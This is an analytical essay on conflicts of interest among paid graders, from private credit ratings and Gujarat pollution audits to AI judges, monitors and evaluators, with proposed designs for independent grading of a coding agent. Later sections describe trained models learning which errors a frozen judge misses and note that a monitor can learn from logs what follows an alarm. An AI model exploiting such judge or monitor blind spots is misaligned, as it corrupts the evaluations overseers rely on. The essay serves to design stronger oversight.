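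Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, tested whether these private ratings were inflated. Overall, privately rated bonds had capital requirements 0.85 percentage points higher than publicly rated ones, but this average is misleading because riskier companies use private ratings more. The researchers therefore compared bonds from the same issuer at the same time, allowing for features such as maturity and collateral. In that comparison, the privately rated bond's requirement was about 1.9 points lower, roughly the difference between BBB and BB+. When a bond switched between public and private ratings, its requirement was about 1.8 points lower under the private rating.

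The 1.9 points are an average, and a few badly misgraded bonds could account for much of it, because the requirement rises steeply at the bottom of the scale, to 30% in the lowest category.

If the private bonds deserved their better ratings, they should have paid less interest than the same company's public bonds. They paid 0.35 points less, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Gschossmann and colleagues take this as support for rating inflation, but the estimate is so imprecise that private bonds could have paid nearly a full point less, which would mean some of them really were safer.

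Their evidence on why insurers bought these bonds is stronger. The 2021 reform raised capital requirements for some insurers much more than for others, depending on the bonds they already held. The insurers whose requirements rose more then bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they had little capital to spare. Their portfolios looked safer after the reform, but about half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

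### What happened to the bonds

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that of the bonds insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, 64 with private ratings and 172 with public ratings had defaulted by the end of 2025. They counted a bond as defaulted if an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, which includes some bonds that are only close to default.

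Privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted at 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for publicly rated ones. Below investment grade, privately rated bonds did slightly better, at 0.80% compared with 0.87%. After controlling for the bonds' ratings and other features, Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds had a default rate 0.5 percentage points higher, which they equate to one notch of rating inflation. In the higher-rated part of the sample, which they describe as investment grade, the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches. Both figures are rough because there were only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds.

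Privately rated bonds also paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than public ones with the same rating, partly because they are harder to sell. Drexler and Polacek estimated that an insurer selling its industry's entire holding of a privately rated bond would have to offer the buyer about 0.47 points more yield than for a public bond. One notch of extra default risk adds about 0.57 points. Together these explain most of the gap, so studies that measure rating inflation by yields alone will overstate it. Attributing the whole gap to hidden default risk would suggest three notches of inflation across the whole sample. The secrecy of the rating may itself make the bonds harder to sell.

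Bond buyers had already priced in the risk that private ratings understated. Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for a bond's yield, knowing that its rating was private added almost nothing to their prediction of default. But the regulator's formula used ratings at face value, so it treated a private BBB the same as a public one.

### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

A third study, by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, used impairments, the losses that insurers record in their accounts. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to be impaired as publicly rated assets with the same grade, which suggests that their ratings were inflated by two to three notches. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated assets less often. The researchers estimated that accurate ratings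 would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

KBRA had an obvious interest in the result and published a detailed reply. In it, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) objected that an impairment is an accounting decision rather than a default, and that the study counted a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million dollars. The data didn't show which agency had rated each bond, so a good agency would share the blame for a bad agency's ratings. They also argued that the capital estimate lowered every private rating by two notches, even though the strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which were about a tenth of privately rated holdings.

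Drexler and Polacek's work partly answers the first objection, because they used defaults to find inflation, but it complicates the last one. Both their study and the Columbia study found that private ratings were too generous overall. However, Drexler and Polacek found inflation among the safer bonds and none among the riskier ones, whereas the Columbia study's strongest results, on KBRA's reading, were among the riskier ones. Both studies rely on rare events during fairly good years.

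Cox and colleagues also called the capital shortfall insignificant, putting it at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the capital that life insurers hold. But insurers hold far more capital than they are required to, so the shortfall is larger as a share of the requirement. By KBRA's own figures, required capital would rise by nearly 5%, lowering the industry's ratio of actual to required capital from 868% to 830%. Using a different method, Gschossmann and colleagues estimated that inflated ratings had cut the industry's required capital by about 4%. That doesn't threaten the average insurer, but some are much more exposed than others. At the end of 2024, six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds.

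In 2024 NAIC analysts warned that relying on private ratings without adjustment could leave insurers short of capital, as ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported. They had examined 109 securities that NAIC staff graded first and an agency later rated privately. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. The NAIC withdrew the report after the industry objected. The comparison probably overstated the inflation, because an insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when it thinks the NAIC's grade is too low, so even honest agencies would look generous.

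### Who gains from a high grade

When S&P charged investors in the early 1970s, it gave stricter ratings than Moody's, which charged issuers. But private letter ratings, which Drexler and Polacek describe as also paid for by investors, are more generous than public ratings paid for by issuers. The two groups of investors wanted different things from a rating. Investors in 1972 used ratings to decide whether a bond was safe, so an inflated rating could lose them money. A life insurer can judge a bond's risk from its price and needs the rating mainly to reduce its capital requirement. If the insurer later fails, its policyholders bear part of the loss.

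It isn't always clear who pays for a private rating. KBRA's disclosure lists issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters of debt as sources of its rating fees. The uncertainty matters less because the issuer and the insurer both gain from a high grade. Ratings from the 1970s can't be compared cleanly with today's private ones, since the agencies, bonds and rules all differ. But the insurers' behaviour after the 2021 reform supports the same explanation, because those that had come to gain most from a high grade bought more private ratings than the others.

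John Moody, by contrast, sold the first bond ratings to readers, in a printed volume in 1909. No regulation used ratings then, so readers could not use them to reduce a capital requirement and bought them only for the information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings moved bond yields and narrowed the gap between what better- and worse-informed investors knew.

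Even without a regulation, an investor may want a particular rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings favored the positions their investor clients already held. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably more likely to notice it.

*Conflicts of Interest, Low-Quality Ratings, and Meaningful Reform* (Calomiris and Mason, 2010) extends the argument to corporate governance ratings, which grade how well companies are run. Pension and mutual funds use them when voting their shares. No regulator requires the ratings or licenses the firms that sell them, so bad ones should lose customers. But Daines, Gow and Larcker tested four leading ratings and found that three predicted company performance poorly or not at all, and that the four correlated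 little with one another.

Calomiris and Mason blame the funds, because a fund manager who follows a well-known rating has some protection against lawsuits and client complaints, whether or not the rating is any good. An established rater gives more protection than a better but newer one, which weakens competition. Some governance raters also sell consulting to the companies they rate. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because good governance may simply be hard to measure. Some earlier studies also found that the ratings predicted performance, although rating firms had sponsored part of that research.

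Calomiris and Mason anticipated the problem with private ratings in 2010, when they argued that inflated credit ratings suit banks and insurers because they reduce the capital those firms must hold. They considered low-quality ratings more harmful than inflated ones, since a buyer who knows that every rating is two notches too high can subtract two notches. Drexler and Polacek's results suggest that private ratings have both faults. Within the investment-grade range, lower private ratings did little to predict a higher risk of default.

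This weakens the case for simply changing who pays. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business, but argues that ending payment by issuers wouldn't be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency also needs customers who lose money when its ratings are wrong.

### Who pays and picks AI evaluators

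AI evaluators don't yet have a comparable record of grades and later failures, but their funding is easier to trace. The best-documented dispute concerns FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics made by Epoch AI, a research organisation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while other leading models scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test and that Epoch hadn't disclosed this until the day of the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

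Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was withholding to test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

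A maths problem with a definite answer leaves little room for lenient marking, so the concern was that a company with the solutions could train its model on them, or use the problems to decide which version to release. None of the documents shows that OpenAI did either. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the reported score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on the held-back problems. Epoch was still preparing those problems when the dispute began.

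A hidden set of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 50 hidden problems and the 250 known ones, its scores on the two sets could easily differ by up to 13 points by chance. A score of 25% on the known problems and 15% on the hidden ones would therefore be suspicious but not conclusive.

Arena has a more direct financial tie to the companies it grades, since it sells evaluations to companies on its public leaderboard. A rating agency can please all its clients by raising every rating, but Arena ranks its customers against one another. It can't move one model up without moving another down, and the company that loses a place has a reason to complain. The more likely danger is that Arena favours its largest customers by giving them more private tests or more data. Singh and colleagues documented unequal access of this kind, but that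 isn't evidence that Arena changed anyone's score for money.

METR has gone furthest in refusing company money. In November 2026, its website lists foundations, individual donors and the AI Security Institute among its funders, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR promises to disclose, in each assessment of a company, any conflict of interest it can't remove.

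METR still can't choose its subjects freely. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says its work as an outside auditor depends partly on AI companies' willingness to work with it and give it the access it needs. Barnes explains that METR also competes with those companies for staff, so some of its researchers could expect to find work at a company they have assessed. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and donors who support that mission may find an alarming report more persuasive than a reassuring one. That would push its grades in the opposite direction from a developer's money. There is no evidence that pressure from companies or donors has changed a METR result.

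Evaluators also routinely use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges, including to grade answers from the same companies' models. The judge's developer collects the same fee whether the grade is high or low, so it gains nothing directly from grading leniently in general. It does gain if its judge ranks its own models above a competitor's. Some judges do rank their own company's model first, but preference leakage could cause that without anyone intending it.

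## Which reforms have worked for human raters and auditors

The best evidence that a reform can make paid graders more honest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for about half of the plants.

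Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, required auditors to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed a false report.

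Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

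1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

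The accuracy score averaged an auditor's errors, so readings that were too high could offset those too low. It therefore penalised consistent understatement more than carelessness.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The results for dust in chimney gases suggest that auditors had been inventing readings just under the legal limit, which let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

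The table combines all the pollutants, using figures calculated from the study's regression results.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the dust limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

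About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants were the most likely to face severe penalties if an audit was honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

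The size of the fall in pollution depends on a few plants with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the study's funders, gives early results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections from two to four a year. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. That is close to the capped figure for the audits, so it isn't clear that better audits reduced pollution more than extra inspections did.

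### The same auditors under two sets of rules

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. Across both years, Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

This means the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. Higher income can't explain the difference either, because a firm could have spent the extra money on better work at all its plants. These firms behaved like the opportunistic agencies in Lo's model of reputation, which are honest only when it is in their interest.

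The evidence is weaker after accounting for each plant's actual pollution. In the smaller set of readings with matching back-checks, the same firms still understated pollution less under the new rules, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

### Which part made the difference

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a secret payment from the plant. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

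Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But by about the same time, auditors had seen how the formula scored their first-year readings, and the number of firms working under the new rules had grown from 18 to 27. Either change could explain part of the increase in reported pollution.

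Higher pay may not reduce corruption without checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

The reform appears to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people doing the back-checks.

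### Advance fees and compulsory disclosure

Credit rating reforms haven't had a comparable experiment, so the case for them relies more on theory. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with S&P, Moody's and Fitch that issuers would pay for the initial analysis in advance. The deal reportedly covered only structured products and lasted three years.

In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit rating agencies, paying the agency before it rates an issuer removes its motive to inflate the rating, but the issuer can still hide a bad one. Requiring disclosure of the rating prevents this, and the two reforms together give the best result possible with the information the agency has.

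In the earlier worked example, where 82% of investors trust ratings at face value, advance fees make the agency honest and raise the total surplus from about 16 to about 28. Investors should pay no more than 5 for an investment with a bad rating, but if the issuer hides the rating, trusting investors assume nothing is wrong and pay 21. Informed investors refuse to buy at that price. Compulsory disclosure brings the price down to 5. This raises the average surplus only slightly, to 28.5, but saves each trusting investor 16 whenever an investment gets a bad rating.

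Both reforms leave gaps. Disclosure rules can't easily cover informal conversations. If an agency hints that a rating would be bad before the issuer orders it, the issuer can go elsewhere and has nothing to disclose. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a regulator may need to audit for this. They also acknowledge that repeated dealings could restore an agency's motive to inflate ratings, since an issuer that pays in advance for one rating can still take its next bond to a more generous agency.

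Advance fees also weaken the motive to work carefully, as any flat fee does. If accurate rating takes effort, the agency's ratings in the model become no more accurate than a coin toss, so issuers stop buying them. The problem is less serious if accuracy comes mainly from a rating method the agency develops before collecting fees. Bolton and colleagues want regulators to enforce minimum standards for rating methods. Back-checks gave Gujarat's flat-fee auditors a reason to do the work.

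Bolton and colleagues also consider making every issuer buy ratings from both of the model's two agencies. Neither agency could then lose a sale by being honest, and the issuer couldn't drop the worse rating. But agencies with guaranteed customers could charge very high fees unless someone regulated the price.

### Who should order the rating

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's hidden-effort model, whether issuers or investors should order ratings depends on how good the typical project looks before anyone rates it.

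If the average project would lose money, nobody will fund a project without a rating. The issuer is then willing to pay for a careful rating, and it makes no difference who orders it. If the average project is profitable, the issuer can raise money without a rating and won't pay much for one, so the agency puts in less effort. Ratings are more accurate in this case when investors order them, but investors also order them for projects so promising that the check isn't worth its cost. Investors can't agree to do without ratings, because one of them could secretly order a rating and fund only the projects that passed. Investor-ordered ratings therefore do better than issuer-ordered ones for moderately promising projects, but worse for near-certain ones.

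This comparison assumes that investors who don't pay can't see the rating. If they can, each investor has a reason to wait for someone else to buy it. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors order ratings would reduce the bias from ratings shopping, but warned that this free-riding could leave nobody willing to fund the ratings. Cole and Cooley (2023) conclude in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* that investor payment is efficient if the market can overcome free-riding, but produces too little information if it can't. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh are less optimistic because investors in their model order too many ratings even when they can keep them private.

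The private ratings that US life insurers use largely avoid free-riding because few people see them, but they were still inflated. The theoretical case for letting investors order ratings assumes that investors want accurate ones.

### Why accuracy pay can delay corrections

Paying for accuracy can make a rating agency slow to admit its mistakes. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show this in a version of their model where the agency rates the same project twice.

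Suppose an agency earns 100 if its first rating proves right. If it can earn 60 by correctly downgrading a project it first rated too highly, the original mistake may cost it only 40, so it has less reason to be careful at the start. If it earns nothing for the downgrade, it has no reason to look at the project again. The best contract therefore pays something for a correction, but less than everyone would choose once the mistake has happened. As a result, the agency investigates too little and some bad projects keep their high ratings.

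Downgrades tend to come late. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite Covitz and Harrison's finding that about 75% of the price change linked to a typical corporate bond downgrade happens before the announcement. Rating agencies don't have contracts like the one in the model, but Kashyap and Kovrijnykh argue that reputation can reward accuracy in much the same way. If so, slow downgrades don't necessarily indicate a conflict of interest. Who pays may matter too, since Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that Moody's reacted to bad news more slowly than Rapid Ratings, a small agency paid by investors.

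The Gujarat experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because each visit produced new readings and auditors didn't have to revise old ones.

### Limits on other services and compulsory rotation

Most reforms that governments have adopted still let the client choose and pay the grader. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later rules restrict the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and other rules place similar limits on rating agencies. An auditor therefore has less to lose by displeasing a client, but it can still lose the audit itself.

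The effect of the other auditing reforms in Sarbanes-Oxley is hard to isolate, because the act also created a body to inspect and discipline auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

There is indirect evidence that commercial pressure affects ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

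Another reform requires companies to change auditors regularly. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation, but the United States didn't adopt it. The European Union did, in a 2014 regulation that generally limits an audit firm to ten years with the same bank, insurer or listed company. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids. A 2013 EU rule also requires rotation of rating agencies for some complex securities.

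Rotation limits how much an auditor can earn from one client, but a reputation for leniency can still help it win the next. Rotation wasn't enough by itself under Gujarat's old system, where auditors understated pollution despite a three-year limit. It also has a drawback in financial auditing, because each new auditor must learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators who assign financial auditors might appoint them for longer than a year.

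### The power to contest ratings

US insurance regulators have gradually taken more control over private ratings, as Drexler and Polacek describe. Starting with filings for 2019, insurers had to submit proof of the rating for newer privately rated securities and update it every year. From 2022, they also had to submit the agency's report explaining the rating. Since 2024, a security without that report can receive a grade equivalent to CCC, with a capital requirement of 23.8%. For a $100 million bond that would otherwise count as BBB, a missing report would raise the insurer's required capital by about $22 million.

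Since 1 January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to contest a rating they don't consider a reasonable assessment of risk. They can compare the security with similar ones rated by other agencies, check whether its yield fits its rating, and make their own assessment.

Of the adopted reforms, this is the most similar to Gujarat's back-checks, but the regulators choose which ratings to challenge instead of checking a random sample. That lets them concentrate on suspicious cases, though an agency may learn how to avoid attention. Inflation shared by all the agencies can show up in bond yields but not in comparisons between agencies, though yields also reflect how hard private bonds are to sell.

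The power's first year has been difficult. In June hackers breached the system that assigns regulatory grades to insurers' investments, and the NAIC extended its deadlines for private ratings. Some systems were still offline in late August (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*). In September the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*). The same month, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) described new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance.

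Investors who use private ratings say that the agencies apply rigorous standards and that the secrecy only protects sensitive information. Drexler and Polacek argue that confidentiality alone can't explain why the insurers hit hardest by the 2021 capital reform turned to private ratings more than others did. In October, life insurers also opposed a separate proposal on capital for asset-backed securities, according to St. Clair's *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (2026).

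## Structural remedies for AI graders

A developer can freeze an AI grader, hide whose work it is grading, and have it grade the same work again with no memory of the first time. No regulator could do these things to a human auditor. They make the training tie fairly easy to cut. The selection and payment ties involve people and companies, so cutting them requires much the same rules that auditors and rating agencies need.

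### Cutting the training tie

To freeze a grader, a developer stores one version of its parameters, instructions and settings. The training program can request grades but can't change any of these. A company that rents its grader from another developer needs a dated version that the supplier has promised not to alter. If it can't get one, it should run an open model on its own machines.

In the experiment by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, bad early labels did much less lasting damage when the judge was frozen, which supports freezing graders. But the graded model learns which errors a frozen grader misses. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, an unchanged judge accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training than before.

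So the developer has to replace the grader from time to time. It collects recent answers from the graded model, has people or tests label them, trains a new grader on those labels alone, and freezes that grader too. The new grader is rewarded for matching the labels, so lenient grading doesn't increase its reward, and λ is zero in the formula *b* = λ/(2*f*). Labels are the main cost. A set of 400 answers known to be bad is enough to measure a false-pass rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points, but the developer needs a fresh set for each new grader because the graded model's mistakes change.

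Using a grader from another developer also removes the training link, since updates to the graded model can't change the grader. It does much less to reduce shared errors, which are common even among leading models from rival companies. Models from different companies can also be closely related if one was trained on the other's answers. A developer therefore needs a record of which models generated text in its training data, so that it can avoid using them or their close relatives as graders. The record will be incomplete because training data from the web contains a lot of text from unidentified models.

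To hide authorship, the program that sends work to the grader deletes names and phrases such as "your own", then pastes each item into a new conversation to avoid self-attribution bias. The grader's instructions should also leave out what will happen after a low grade, and calibration tests should use the same instructions. Otherwise the grader may make different errors in use from those the developer measured in testing.

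A monitor is harder to blind because it may need to know which agent is acting and what that agent has permission to do, and it may learn from the logs it reads what happens after an alarm.

### Cutting the selection tie

Naming the grader before anyone sees the results is the simplest protection against shopping for a favorable one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators record a plan before testing, document any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. For an AI judge, the plan would specify the exact version, the instructions, the number of runs, and the pass mark. A developer that wants to keep the instructions secret can publish a hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

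A developer that names one judge in advance can't pick the highest of several grades. But it could try several judges on an earlier version of its model and then name the one that gave the highest grades.

Drawing the judge at random from an approved pool, after the product team has handed over its final version, prevents the team from picking a lenient judge. The team must also be kept from removing strict judges from the pool. If the judges' leniency follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a team that could strike the two strictest of five judges before the draw would raise its expected grade by 0.55σ, almost as much as it would gain by choosing the higher of two independent grades. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes letting a company object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but not choose a replacement.

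Picking a judge at random is fair on average but adds noise, because judges often disagree about which model is best. Averaging three judges' scores reduces the noise but triples the cost.

A team that dislikes its grade can also make a trivial change and submit again. If every request to a judge passes through one server that logs the result, and the company publishes the log, readers can see, for example, that a score of 80 came on the fifth attempt. If the judge is publicly available, though, a team can practise on its own copy, and the log won't show those attempts.

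Monitors raise a different problem because a product team can unintentionally choose a weak one, especially when other people bear most of the harm from the bad actions it misses. Letting a security team with no delivery targets choose removes the pressure to release, but that team may choose a monitor that wastes other people's time on false alarms. An executive responsible for both safety and delivery could avoid this by deciding, before anyone tests the monitors, how many reviews are worth doing to avoid missing one bad action. The testers also have to plant bad actions in the logs so that they can tell what each monitor missed.

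### Cutting the payment tie

A company can easily loosen the financial tie between its AI graders and the products they grade. It can pay for judges and monitors from a central budget, at the same price for a pass or a fail, and not let product managers decide whether to renew the contract. When the evaluator and the developer are separate companies, a third party has to collect the money and choose the evaluator.

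*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a way to fund and assign the work of independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund. A separately governed administrator would assign the evaluators and pay them as they reached milestones, such as delivering their evidence. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met its standards for expertise, security and staffing. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

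Similar funds already exist. US public companies and broker-dealers pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors. Drug companies have helped pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million, for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

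These examples show that the arrangement is workable, but not that it makes grades more accurate. The best evidence for greater accuracy is still the Gujarat experiment, which combined central payment with random assignment and back-checks.

A pooled fund can also fail, because evaluators now have to please its administrator and companies have a reason to lobby the administrator. Fixed pay also gives evaluators little reason to work hard. Under the proposal, an oversight body would review randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones, and those that had drawn credible complaints. Evaluators would redo unsupported work at their own expense, and those with serious or repeated faults would temporarily receive no new assignments.

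Governments could also do some of the grading themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems in high-risk industries and found that public bodies did more of the work where potential harm, uncertainty, secrecy and the cost of checking were high. It recommends that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests, while private auditors handle more routine work under public supervision. It estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff. The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work.

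### The arithmetic of back-checks

Where a tie remains, random back-checks can make inflation unprofitable. Suppose that inflating a grade gains the grader *g*. Someone rechecks a share *f* of all grades, a recheck exposes an inflated grade with probability *d*, and exposure costs the grader *L*. The expected loss from inflating one grade is *f* · *d* · *L*, so honesty pays when

*f* · *d* · *L* ≥ *g*.

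If *f* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5, rechecks expose one inflated grade in ten, so *L* must be at least ten times *g*. The table gives the smallest sufficient *L*, as a multiple of *g*, for other values of *f* and *d*.

| Share of grades rechecked | Recheck exposes 90% of inflated grades | Recheck exposes 50% | Recheck exposes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 40 | 200 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 10 | 50 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 4 | 20 |

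Doubling the number of rechecks helps exactly as much as doubling the chance that each one works, so a company with a limited budget can compare the costs of the two.

Rechecks can also wrongly condemn honest grades. If they do so with probability *e*, an honest grader expects to lose *f* · *e* · *L* per grade, and the condition becomes *f*(*d* − *e*)*L* ≥ *g*. With *e* at 0.1 and the other figures unchanged, *L* must rise to 12.5 times *g*. An honest grader would then lose an average of a quarter of *g* per grade, and some good evaluators might decide not to take part.

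Delays in rechecking matter if a grader receives a single penalty, such as removal, no matter how many grades it inflated. Suppose recheck results arrive only after 100 grades. A grader that inflates all of them is almost certain to be exposed, but it has already gained 100*g*, so *L* must be about 100*g* instead of 10*g* to deter it. A separate penalty for each exposed grade avoids this increase.

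For a model in training, *L* can be a deduction from its reward. If the training program keeps every reward between 0 and 1, *L* can be at most 1. At *f* · *d* = 0.1, any *g* above 0.1 then makes inflating a grade worthwhile. Removing the grader's stake in the system it grades, which sets *g* to zero, is more reliable than trying to outweigh *g* with penalties.

Removing a frozen judge from the pool stops it from grading but doesn't deter it, because it can't learn from a penalty. At the same rates, a judge would give ten inflated grades on average by the time a recheck exposed one, and the company would want several exposures before deciding that the judge was biased and not just mistaken. Retraining can correct the fault, but the company should test the new version as if it were a new judge.

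Threatening a model with retraining could deter it only if the model took its own future into account. The threat would then give it the kind of stake that the other remedies try to remove.

For a firm, *L* can include fines, lost clients and a lost licence. If an inflated report secures a renewal worth $500,000 in profit, *L* must be $5 million. An evaluator whose whole business is worth $2 million can't lose that much, and its owners may be able to start again under another name. Large evaluators have more to lose but are also more likely to have a client too valuable to offend.

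### A worked design for a coding agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that fixes software bugs and won't release a new version unless at least 65% of its patches are acceptable. A patch can pass the software's tests and still create a security hole, so the company also needs judges to read the code and a monitor to watch what the agent does while it works.

| Grader | Who picks it | Who pays | What it sees |
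|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI judges | Random draw from a pool of eight, kept by an evaluation office that reports to the board's audit committee | Central budget, at the same price for a pass or a fail | The task and the patch, without the author's name or the release rule |
| Human reviewers for back-checks | Random draw from a list of outside engineers | Audit committee, at a fixed fee per patch | The task and the patch, without the judges' verdicts |
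| Monitor | Security team | Central budget | The agent's actions and permissions |
| Outside evaluator | Industry fund, or the audit committee until a fund exists | Whoever picks it | Everything, including the log of all submissions |

The product team hands over the final version of its agent, which then writes patches for 1,000 tasks the team hasn't seen. The evaluation office draws the judges only after the patches are written. It excludes models related to the agent and any model that wrote the agent's training data. It also excludes the judge that supplied rewards during training, because the agent has had thousands of chances to learn what that judge wrongly accepts. An automatic formatter gives all the code the same layout, and the office reruns the tests to confirm that each patch still behaves the same way. Before reading a patch, each judge writes down what a correct fix must do,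 which adapts Zhou's method of making a judge commit to its own answer first. A patch passes if two of the three judges accept it.

Suppose the judges pass 700 of 1,000 patches. The human reviewers recheck a random fifth of all the patches, including 140 that passed. The office also slips in 40 patches with known faults, and the reviewers catch 20 of them, so *d* is about 0.5. The reviewers find faults in 14 of the 140 passed patches. Since they catch only about half of all faults, about 28 of the 140, or 20%, are probably bad. Assuming the judges were right about the patches they rejected, about 560 of the 1,000 are acceptable. The agent's corrected score is 56%, below the pass mark, with a margin of about 7 points from sampling alone.

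At an hour per patch and $100 an hour, the 240 reviews cost $24,000. A company that released a version every week would spend about $1.25 million a year. It could use smaller samples for minor updates, but the evaluation office would have to decide which ones qualified, because the product team would be tempted to call every update minor.

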